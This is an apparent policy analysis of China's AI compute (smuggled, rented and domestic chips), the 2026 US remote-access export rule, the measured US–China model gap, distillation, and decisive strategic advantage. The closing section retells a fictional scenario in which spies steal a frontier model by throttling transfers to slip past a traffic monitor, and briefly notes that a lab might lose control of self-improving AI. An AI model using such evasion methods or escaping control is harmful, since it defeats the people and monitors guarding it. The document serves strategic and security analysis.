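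For the first, it added up the missing or diverted chips described in indictments and news reports, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly 90% of that total. In the larger, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed most of them on to China. The indictment gives a specific figure only for servers worth $510 million. The other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

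Epoch AI then reduces the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It scales the result up to include undiscovered smuggling. Its middle assumption is that journalists and investigators have found about a quarter of the trade, but it considers rates from 10% to 80%. The estimate depends more on this detection rate than on any other assumption. If 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, the total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80%, but 1.5 million at 10%. Epoch AI based the rate partly on how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling.

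The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters had found dozens of dealers in 2024, many selling dozens of chips a month and some handling orders for hundreds or thousands. Epoch AI assumes that between 38 and 150 dealers operated that year and that most sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips each. It also assumes that dealers handle about 82% of the trade, since some buyers arrange their own smuggling. For example, if 75 dealers sold 2,000 chips each, they would sell 150,000, and the total would be about 183,000 with the chips that buyers arranged to smuggle themselves.

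The first method's middle estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the second's is 700,000. Their closeness is somewhat reassuring, but the methods aren't fully independent because some of the same chips probably appear in both.

ChinaTalk's estimate is lower, at 452,000, partly because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 belonged to Nvidia's powerful Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. A single news story can also change these figures a good deal. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after the Supermicro case became public.

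By Epoch AI's count, smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025, partly because BIS had stopped sales of the H20. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of chips during the ban, between April and July 2025. This is fairly good evidence that the ban led some Chinese companies to buy chips illegally, though smugglers also had better chips to offer by then.

### Megaspeed's missing chips

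Megaspeed began renting out computing power in 2023. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion, according to press investigations that Epoch AI cites. But when Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of only about 86,000. The other 50,000 are suspected to have gone to China. Most of them were apparently Blackwells, so together they would have about as much computing power as 111,000 H100s.

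Nobody has proved this in court. The gap between the two counts could have an innocent explanation, such as equipment in storage or at a site that Nvidia didn't visit. Under Epoch AI's model, it is possible that none of the missing processors reached China. The Justice Department has opened a criminal investigation into whether any did. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, was criticized because his department had not put Megaspeed on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist.

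Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his post in November 2026 after reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive who is allegedly a Chinese spy. The board reinstated him 11 days later. He told Congress that he had not believed she was a spy and that Nvidia had broken no trade laws.

### Renting chips abroad

If Megaspeed did send chips to China, the risk may have been unnecessary, because it could have kept them in Malaysia and rented them to Chinese companies. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The provider shipped nothing to the customer, so it did not need an export license for the service.

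Southeast Asian data centres grew quickly after 2022. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips, and Alibaba and ByteDance trained models there. By renting, a Chinese laboratory gets Nvidia's newest chips, with the manufacturer's support, without paying smugglers. But someone else controls the chips, and another government can cut off access to them.

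The Institute for Progress projects that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to a Nikkei Asia report that Singh summarises. It made this projection before the new rule could have any effect. ChinaTalk's estimate of rented compute is higher, at about 1.03 million H100-equivalents in early 2026, or 36% of the total, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The bottom of that range would be about a quarter of the total, so the two estimates may be consistent. Most of the uncertainty comes from large projects in Southeast Asia, especially one in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and the American company Oracle.

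ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use these chips for large training runs, because data takes too long to travel between China and the data centre. This delay seems unlikely to be a serious obstacle, since nearly all the traffic in a training run is between chips in the same building, and the engineers only have to send instructions and receive results. Chinese limits on sending users' data abroad may be a bigger problem.

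Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which American companies are not allowed to sell to China. If he is right, the labs either rented the chips or bought them from smugglers.

### The remote-access rule

A new US rule on renting remote access to advanced AI chips took effect on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule but describes it as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that the government was divided over the rule.

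Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre outside the United States if it knows the data centre gives certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million units of TPP. These companies have their headquarters or a parent company in Macau or in any of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China. BIS decides applications case by case.

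The threshold is low. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so about 758 of them reach the threshold of 12,000,000. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates this as 95 servers with eight chips each. With Nvidia's newer B300, 223 chips would be enough. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips, so any data centre that offers a Chinese laboratory enough compute for one is far above the threshold. Data centres that share their work count as one.

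The rule also applies to chips already in a data centre. If the operator starts renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold, BIS treats this as a new transfer that needs a licence. Operators that were already doing this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also covers remote access used to train or supply models for Chinese companies, so a company cannot avoid it by having someone else train a model for it.

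Suppliers must find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. If the data centre refuses to say, the US Bureau of Industry and Security will presume that the supplier knew about any Chinese customers, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any use, because BIS sees a high risk that the chips will end up in China. American-owned recipients are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports, but the limit on renting still applies to them. An American cloud company could therefore import chips into Malaysia without this licence, but it would still need a licence to rent 1,000 H100s there to ByteDance.

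BIS also says some of this renting was illegal all along. It now reads its 2023 controls as covering any data centre that a Chinese company uses for more than half of its computing power, and it asks companies that broke them to report themselves. National Law Review finds this reading hard to reconcile with how BIS had previously applied the controls.

### Gaps in the rule

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States. Chips there have not been exported, so the text of the rule does not prevent a Chinese company from renting them.

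There is also some doubt whether BIS has the power to regulate renting at all. The law lets it control exports of goods, software and technology, and the agency supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it clear authority over cloud services. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate has not. The commentary in ChinaTechNews criticises the rule for controlling the hardware but not the renting itself. That is only partly fair, because BIS claims that a change of use counts as a transfer. If a court rejected that claim, the rule might cover only new shipments, and Chinese companies could keep renting chips already in foreign data centres.

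The rule requires providers of "significant" computing power to apply within 90 days but, as WilmerHale notes, does not define "significant". Case-by-case review also leaves a lot to officials' judgement. Under the same standard, BIS approved about a quarter of the chips that companies asked to sell to China.

Computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that a user sees, needs no licence if the exporter reports it. This matters for companies such as ByteDance, whose main business depends on these systems. The exception does not cover systems that generate new content, but the same chips can run both kinds of system, and outsiders would struggle to check which kind they are running.

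Splitting contracts into small pieces looks less promising. Chinese companies would need more than 1,350 separate data centres just below the threshold to hold the 1.03 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates they rent, and none of these centres would be big enough to train a frontier model. The rule is too new to have had a measurable effect, but Alibaba has warned that it may lower its computing target, which suggests that the company expects the rule to have an effect.

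### China's compute by source

The table below gives ChinaTalk's early 2026 estimates. It includes only one estimate of smuggled chips, because adding Epoch AI's would count the same chips twice. Using Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 instead would raise the total to about 3.05 million. The table excludes the H200s and MI325Xs that BIS approved, because few had been delivered. Some chips may still be counted twice. A Megaspeed processor, for example, belongs in the second row if it went to China and in the fourth if it stayed in Malaysia, but the two estimates use separate evidence, so both could include it.

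| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

The chips inside China total about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. That is 9% of the 20 million that the leading chip designers had supplied worldwide, close to Epoch AI's figure of 10%. Counting rented chips raises the share to about 14%.

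If the new rule ended renting completely, Chinese companies would lose more than a third of their compute. The chips that BIS approved for sale by May 2026 would make up for most or all of that loss if Nvidia and AMD delivered them and Beijing allowed them in.

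## How large the US lead is and how long it would last

In 2026 the best Chinese models have mostly performed about as well as American models released four to eight months earlier. The American advantage in computing power suggests a gap of about a year or more, so Chinese laboratories must be making up part of the difference in other ways. How long the lead lasts depends largely on whether they can keep doing so.

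### How researchers measure the gap

Analysts usually measure the US lead by counting the months between the release of an American model and the release of a Chinese model that does equally well on the same tests. Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Every model at the top of this index since 2023 has been American.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests models, borrows a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ, and looks for the values that best fit the results. The chance that a model solves a task is

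p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. On CAISI's ability scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) rated DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On a task that the DeepSeek model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) applied the same method to a newer Chinese model.

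The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has compared models on 70 tests of narrow hacking skills, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) quotes the results in *Import AI 465*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* uses a separate index for cyber skills. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculates lags from the general index of the ranking company Artificial Analysis.

| Models tested | Kind of test | Months behind | Reported by |
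|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, average since 2023 | General | 7 (range 4–14) | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, January–May 2026 | General | 4 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4–7 | Clark |
| Open-weight models, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 | Epoch AI |

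Some rows cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rather than Chinese models. The two groups overlap heavily because the best open-weight models are Chinese. In Epoch AI's May data, Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.6 also scored slightly higher than Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max.

These figures show no clear trend. UK AISI measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its tests the gap has narrowed. But Epoch AI's cyber estimate from October 2026 is near the top of UK AISI's newer range, and its general estimate for open-weight models is four months, up from three.

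The best evidence that China is catching up comes from Bloomberg Intelligence. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (Business Times, 2026) reports that the US lead on LiveBench, a public set of questions and puzzles, fell from 15% early in the year to 9% in May and 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. The 3% gap is a difference in scores, 81.1 against 83.4, and doesn't convert easily into months. When leading models can answer most of a test's questions, their scores are close even if they differ a good deal on harder work.

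Chinese models compare less well with American ones on harder tests. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Moonshot's newest model on a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious kind of break-in, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the flaws. But Kimi K3 completed the network attack in one of its ten attempts, so it may be dangerous even if it is well behind.

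China's position doesn't depend on one exceptional laboratory, because different companies have led the Chinese field at different times. By CAISI's tests, Moonshot had the best Chinese model in November 2025 and DeepSeek in April 2026, and Z.ai probably had the world's best open-weight model in June.

### Why every figure is uncertain

Developers choose which results to publish and can train a model on material that resembles well-known tests. On the tests that DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which committed to its tests in advance, put the gap at eight months. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

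This seems to be a general problem. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because researchers often use outside companies to run Chinese models, and those companies may run them badly. CAISI avoided this by running V4 Pro itself and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores.

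Measuring the lead in months is also awkward because companies release new models only occasionally. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, between the American models GPT-5 (150.0 in August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5 in November 2025). Its lag is eight months if measured from GPT-5 but five if measured from Gemini 3 Pro. The score also has a wide margin of error. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, and the top of that range is above the central estimate for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same week.

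Outsiders cannot measure AI companies' unreleased models. If an American company tests a finished model for four months before release and a Chinese company tests its own for one month, the real gap is three months longer than the gap between release dates. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April 2026, so a comparison of public models would have missed it. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, though fierce competition at home gives them a reason to release models quickly.

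### How much more compute the United States has

Published ratios of American to Chinese compute range from about 5:1 to about 50:1, mainly because some are based on the chips each country makes and others on the chips each country can use.

The highest ratios of US to Chinese computing power come from the Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). It estimates that the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026 if China neither bought nor smuggled American chips. The ratio excludes chips made before 2026.

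The ratio ranges from 21 to 49, depending on how precisely the chips calculate. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can store each number in four bits instead of eight, which makes them faster but less exact. IFP assumes that Huawei's chips and older Nvidia models can't do this. The ratio is 21 if everyone uses eight bits and 49 if American companies make full use of four. In late 2025, IFP found little sign that laboratories were training large models in four bits, so 21 was the better estimate for training at the time.

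Anthropic cites a study forecasting that the ratio of compute available to each country would be about 11 to 1 if Washington tightened its restrictions, so this figure is also conditional. Epoch AI counted where chips have ended up since 2022 and found a ratio of about 7 to 1, which is closer to the situation without those tighter restrictions.

The ratio of American to Chinese computing power falls when American chips reach Chinese users. As an invented example, suppose American companies make 49 units of computing power in a year and Chinese companies make one. If Chinese companies then buy, smuggle or rent five of the American units, they have six and the Americans have 44, so the ratio drops from 49 to about 7. IFP estimates that unlimited sales of Nvidia's H200 could reduce the ratio for new chips to between 6.7 and 1.2.

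### Turning a ratio into months

How many months or years behind a ratio of 11 to 1 puts China depends on how fast both countries are moving. A simple formula gives a rough estimate of the delay using effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more chips. If a new method halves the computing power needed for a given result, effective compute doubles.

Suppose that effective compute grows by a factor g each year in both countries, that both know the same methods, and that nothing else affects how good their models are. If the United States has R times as much compute as China, then China is now where the United States was t years ago, when American effective compute was smaller by a factor of R. So g^t = R, which gives

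t = ln R / ln g

| American advantage (R) | Lag if g = 5 | Lag if g = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 15 months | 9 months |
| 11 | 18 months | 11 months |
| 21 | 23 months | 13 months |
| 49 | 29 months | 17 months |

These lags are illustrations, not forecasts. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year, so a g of 5 would require methods to become twice as efficient each year, and a g of 15 would require them to become six times as efficient. Researchers disagree widely about how fast methods are actually improving. One LessWrong analysis, *Catch up algorithmic progress*, suggests that the computing power needed to match an existing model may fall 60-fold in a year. A commenter objects that this result depends on a few models, such as xAI's Grok 3, whose developers used far more compute than they needed.

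Because the formula uses logarithms, large changes in compute change the lag only modestly. Doubling the American advantage would add just three to five months, but China would also need far more compute to catch up. To halve its lag at a ratio of 11 to 1, China would need 3.3 times as much compute as it has now, and would then have to increase it as fast as the United States does. To eliminate the lag, it would need 11 times as much.

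Under the formula's assumptions, a seven-month lag would correspond to the US having only 2.6 to 4.9 times as many chips as China. If the US actually has 11 times as many, China's other advantages have the same effect as having two to four times as many chips.

### Why the measured gap is shorter

Chinese laboratories avoid many failed experiments because they are followers. They can read published research, and even when an American company keeps its method secret, they learn from the model's release that the result can be achieved.

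Open-weight releases spread what one laboratory has learned to all the others. Engineers can examine a downloaded model's design, adapt it, or train another model on its answers without asking permission. Moonshot based the design of its Kimi K2 closely on DeepSeek's V3. Americans can use these models too, but they have less to learn from models weaker than their own. A joint congressional report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes open-weight releases as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. Officials may see them that way, but the releases also help Chinese companies catch up with less duplicated work. Anthropic has observed that Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models to themselves, which would weaken this effect.

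China also has plenty of good researchers. A 2025 study from Stanford's Hoover Institution, cited by Fortune, found that China had built a very large group of home-grown AI talent, including nearly all the researchers behind DeepSeek. These researchers achieve a lot with small teams, and Qian notes that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.

National ratios may also be a poor guide to what each laboratory has. *Why America wins*, an analysis by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts that China will be only three to six months behind despite a five-to-one American advantage, and notes that both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses. But the gap is wider for China's start-ups than for the country as a whole. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025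 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

Some of these start-ups partly compensate by using most of their compute for research and training. In the accounts described earlier, Z.ai spent about 95% of its compute budget on these in the first half of 2025, while Anthropic spent 60% of its budget that year on them and the rest on serving users. If Z.ai kept spending at the same rate for the rest of the year, Anthropic spent about 18 times as much on compute in total but only 11 times as much on research and training. By the formula, that would shorten Z.ai's lag by about a sixth. Blablová and Rahman report that two larger companies, ByteDance and Tencent, planned to save their best chips, made by Nvidia, for training and run models for users on Huawei chips.

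### How much distillation contributes

To distil a stronger model, engineers send it many questions, record the answers and any visible reasoning, and train their own model to produce similar text. This is much cheaper than paying experts to write worked solutions, and the engineers don't need to know how the stronger model was built.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying its model Claude in this way. It said they had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with MiniMax responsible for around 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic has since said that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months.

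Anthropic has an interest in these accusations, and outsiders can't check its records. But Helen Toner (2026), a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, also told a Senate committee in April that there was strong evidence of Chinese companies distilling American models.

Chinese laboratories have denied such accusations, Tom's Hardware reports. The director of the White House science office accused Moonshot, without publishing any proof, of distilling Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5. According to ignacyr's blog post *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, Moonshot replied that only 37 days separated the two releases, too few to train a leading model. This is a good argument against Moonshot having built the whole model from Fable 5's answers, but the company could still have used those answers in the last weeks of training, or used older versions of Claude before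 that.

Even if the copying happened, it is unclear how much it helped. If each of Alibaba's messages produced 1,000 tokens of text, the total would be about 150 billion tokens, or 0.5% of a typical 30-trillion-token pre-training dataset. That amount could still be valuable in later stages of training, which use much less data and depend more on its quality. At the same length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total only 150 million tokens, which seems far too little to explain its progress unless Anthropic missed most of the activity or DeepSeek also copied other models.

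*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that people exaggerate how much Chinese laboratories gain from distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Beren agrees that answers from a frontier model are an efficient way to get a new model started on reasoning, but he doesn't think they are the main source of Chinese progress. After that start, a laboratory can improve its model by having it attempt problems and rewarding correct answers, which requires compute and good problems but no American model.

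By contrast, IFP estimates that distillation closes about half of the gap and helps Chinese companies as much as four times as many chips would. 80,000 Hours reports this alongside an estimate that compute alone would put China 13 months behind and a measured gap of six and a half months. These figures fit the formula exactly. If the ratio is 16 to 1, four times as many chips would reduce it to 4 to 1, and the logarithm of 4 is half the logarithm of 16. The fit suggests that the figures all express one calculation, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

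IFP's estimate also seems to attribute little to talent, open-weight models and published research, which must explain some of the difference. No public experiment has compared a Chinese laboratory's progress with and without distillation. Half is therefore best treated as an upper estimate. Beren's argument may also be too optimistic for China if each new generation of American models gives Chinese laboratories another head start, because they would miss out on that head start whenever they lost access.

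The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak cyber results. American companies block many requests for help with hacking, so a laboratory that learned from their models would find few good hacking examples to copy. A shortage of compute for long and difficult training tasks could also explain the weakness.

Stopping distillation completely would still leave Chinese developers with other training material. The House committees found that American firms help supply data used to train Chinese models.

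### What would widen the gap

Losing access to rented chips is the most immediate threat to China's position. ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad provide 36% of Chinese compute. If the November 2026 rule on remote access ended all such rentals and nothing replaced them, the US compute advantage would grow by a factor of almost 1.6. By the formula, this would add two or three months to China's lag. The measured gap is about six and a half months, so the total would be roughly nine, also the upper figure in Tom's Hardware's November report on the possible effects of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Most of the effect would appear only in models that Chinese companies have yet to train.

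Anthropic believes the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing off access to both chips and distillation. Twelve months is plausible, since a ratio of 11 to 1 gives a lead of about that much or more when nothing else helps the follower. Twenty-four months is harder to reach because it would take a ratio of 25 to 1 if g were 5, and 225 to 1 if g were 15. Without such a ratio, the United States would have to keep its methods secret as well as restrict access to chips.

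AI that speeds up AI research could widen the gap much more, because the two countries' effective compute would no longer grow at the same rate. Anthropic expects the country with more compute to run more experiments, find better methods sooner and have its best models help build their successors. If American effective compute grew 15-fold a year and China's grew fivefold, an advantage of 11 to 1 would become 33 to 1 after one year.

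The gap would then have to be measured in two ways. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes a backward-looking gap, which is how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now, from a forward-looking gap, which is how long Chinese models will take to become as good as American ones are now. In this example the backward-looking gap would be about 15 months and the forward-looking gap 26 months. Published figures usually measure the backward-looking gap, so they would understate how long China needed to catch up. But Chinese laboratories would soon have capable research models of their own, and might speed up a few months after the Americans did.

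American companies could also widen the gap by keeping their best models private. Chinese laboratories couldn't distil these models without access to them, and would learn less about what is possible. Outside tests might then show the gap shrinking while it was growing. But the companies would give up revenue they need to pay for their data centres.

### What would close the gap

More American chips would help China directly. The sales Washington approved by May 2026 would add between 880,000 and 1.16 million H100-equivalents to China's estimated 2.8 million. If all the chips arrived, they would shorten China's lag by an estimated one to two and a half months under the formula. Unlimited sales could shorten it far more, especially if they left fewer chips for American buyers.

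Slower returns to compute would make the lead less valuable without necessarily making it shorter. If each doubling of compute improved models less than the one before, a Chinese model a year behind might be almost as useful as the newest American one. Something like this may already be true of ordinary work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same programming tasks that produced most of Anthropic's growth, whereas hardly anyone did valuable work with DeepSeek's R1. The lead would still matter for tasks that only the best models can do.

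A rival could close the gap at once by stealing a frontier American model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fit on a one-terabyte drive. The rival would not have to pay to train the model, but would still need enough chips to run it for many users. It would also fall behind again as the American laboratory trained its next model, unless it had stolen the training methods too or kept stealing models.

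## How a rival could gain a decisive advantage

A Chinese laboratory could overtake its American competitors for a few months without giving China power over anyone. A decisive strategic advantage would give China that power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that dominating the world may be much harder than gaining the ability to threaten destruction, which the largest nuclear powers already have.

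An AI lead would become decisive only if it were large and its holder could quickly turn it into military or economic power. Rivals would also have to be unable to copy the technology, sabotage it or deter its use in time. A country might gain such an advantage by using AI to speed up AI research, stealing a leading model, or making better use of slightly weaker ones. It might also benefit from a shock that halts the other side's progress.

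### How large the lead would have to be

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a fairly short lead in superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could be decisive. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, he argues that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as saying that even a few months could be decisive if AI were improving fast enough.

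*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, distinguishes two levels of dominance over a nuclear-armed rival such as the United States, China or Russia. A country with "subnuclear dominance" might have a cyberweapon that could destroy a rival's infrastructure, but the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A country with a "strategic monopoly" could prevent that retaliation, for example by finding every missile submarine or shooting down every missile.

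Only a strategic monopoly would be decisive against another nuclear power, and it would be very hard to achieve. An attacker could not rehearse the whole attack, and could lose several cities if it missed a few of the rival's submarines. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts even if a superintelligence planned them.

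The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it did not dominate the Soviet Union, and its monopoly may not have been enough to do so. Commenters on *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group post by KatjaGrace (2014), disagree about this. One thinks the United States might have succeeded by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another replies that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and would probably have overrun the rest of Europe. A third doubts that any government would accept equal chances of domination and destruction.

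The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that only a fast and unexpected change would give anyone a decisive advantage, because the rest of the world could respond to a slow one. He notes that a project with a $1 billion budget would have only a modest share of world output even after a 10,000-fold increase in productivity. A large state would need a much smaller increase. China produces about a sixth of the world's output, so if its output grew fivefold and nobody else's grew, it would roughly match the rest of the world combined.

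### A small lead that speeds itself up

A laboratory could turn a small lead into a large one by using its models to do AI research. The models would find better training methods, which would produce better models, which would find still better methods. If the laboratory moved through this cycle faster than its rivals, its lead would keep growing.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen et al., 2025) describes this process in a fictional scenario about an American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese one, DeepCent. The scenario has had some influence in Washington. Vice President JD Vance has read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

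The table shows how much OpenBrain's AI systems speed up its search for better methods. At a speed of 3, the company makes as much progress in a week as it would in three weeks without AI. The last column multiplies a two-month lead by each speed to show how long the same research would take without AI.

| Date in the scenario | Research speed | Ordinary research in a two-month lead |
|---|---|---|
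| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 3 months |
| January 2027 | 3 | 6 months |
| March 2027 | 4 | 8 months |
| June 2027 | 10 | 20 months |
| August 2027 | 25 | 50 months |
| September 2027 | 50 | 100 months |

In August 2027, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. Each month OpenBrain does 25 months' worth of ordinary research and DeepCent does 10, so the gap grows by 15 months' worth of ordinary research. The lead still looks small in calendar time, but the two companies' models could differ as much as models released several years apart do today.

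Faster research would also use up the available improvements sooner. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of methods that research at its ordinary pace could improve for only another five to ten years. At 100 times that pace, a laboratory would reach the limit in 18 to 37 days. A rival working at 40 times the ordinary pace, the same speed relative to the leader as in August 2027, would reach it in 46 to 91 days. The leader would have only about one or two months to turn its advantage into something its rival couldn't undo, unless the leader also had far more chips.

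Chips also limit how fast research can go. In the scenario, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human programmers in March 2027, each working 30 times as fast as a person, but its research goes only four times as fast because it still needs computing power to test ideas and extra programmers help less and less. Only half of AI progress in the scenario comes from better methods, and the rest comes from more computing power, so even a tenfold speed-up in methods makes overall progress only about five times as fast.

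It is uncertain how much of this has begun. Rendall and colleagues think we may be seeing its early stages, because AI agents now do a crucial part of the programming at AI companies. But research also requires choosing which ideas to test and recognising which results matter, and in the scenario AI systems learn to do this later than programming. The forecasts have also moved later. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AI that could replace the best programmers, but their median estimates were somewhat later. That July they moved the median another year and a half later.

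Even if AI research does speed itself up, the cycle would favour the side with more computing power, so it would be a poor way for China to overtake the United States. China would first have to take the lead some other way, perhaps by discovering a much more efficient method and keeping it secret. The United States is better placed to use the cycle to widen its lead, which gives Chinese leaders a reason to fear even a modest American lead.

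Secrecy could make such a lead harder to copy. Bostrom (2017) guessed that the leading developer would be a few months ahead of the nearest follower if laboratories were very open, and a couple of years if they were not. The measured American lead of about four to eight months fits his estimate for very open laboratories, so more secrecy could lengthen it.

The leader might also lose control of its AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this highly likely if a laboratory lets AI systems improve their successors at full speed, because the laboratory couldn't safely test the later stages in advance. No country would then have the advantage.

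### Stealing the leading model

*AI 2027* predicted the situation in mid-2026 fairly well. It gave China about 12% of the world's AI computing power, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 10%, and put its fictional Chinese company, DeepCent, about six months behind, within the range of measured gaps. It was wrong that the Chinese government would begin to nationalise AI research that year and move the best researchers into one organisation. Dozens of Chinese companies still compete with one another.

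In the scenario, Chinese spies have worked inside OpenBrain for years and regularly pass on its research secrets. The model is harder to steal because it is a file of about three terabytes on closely guarded servers. Chinese leaders expect only one chance to steal it, so they have to decide whether to take the current model or wait for a better one and risk tighter security.

The thieves act in February 2027. Using an employee's access, they copy about 4% of the model, or roughly 100 gigabytes, from each of 25 servers. They keep the transfer from each server below one gigabyte a second, which is slow enough to avoid an obvious spike in traffic but still gets each piece out in a couple of minutes. The whole operation takes less than two hours. An AI system that monitors traffic detects it too late.

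The theft brings DeepCent level or nearly level with OpenBrain for a short time. By August, DeepCent is working at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has about half as much computing power. If two laboratories start with the same model and one works half as fast, the slower one is three months behind after six months. China would have to steal again to catch up, but after the first theft the American government helps guard the model and eventually catches the last Chinese spy.

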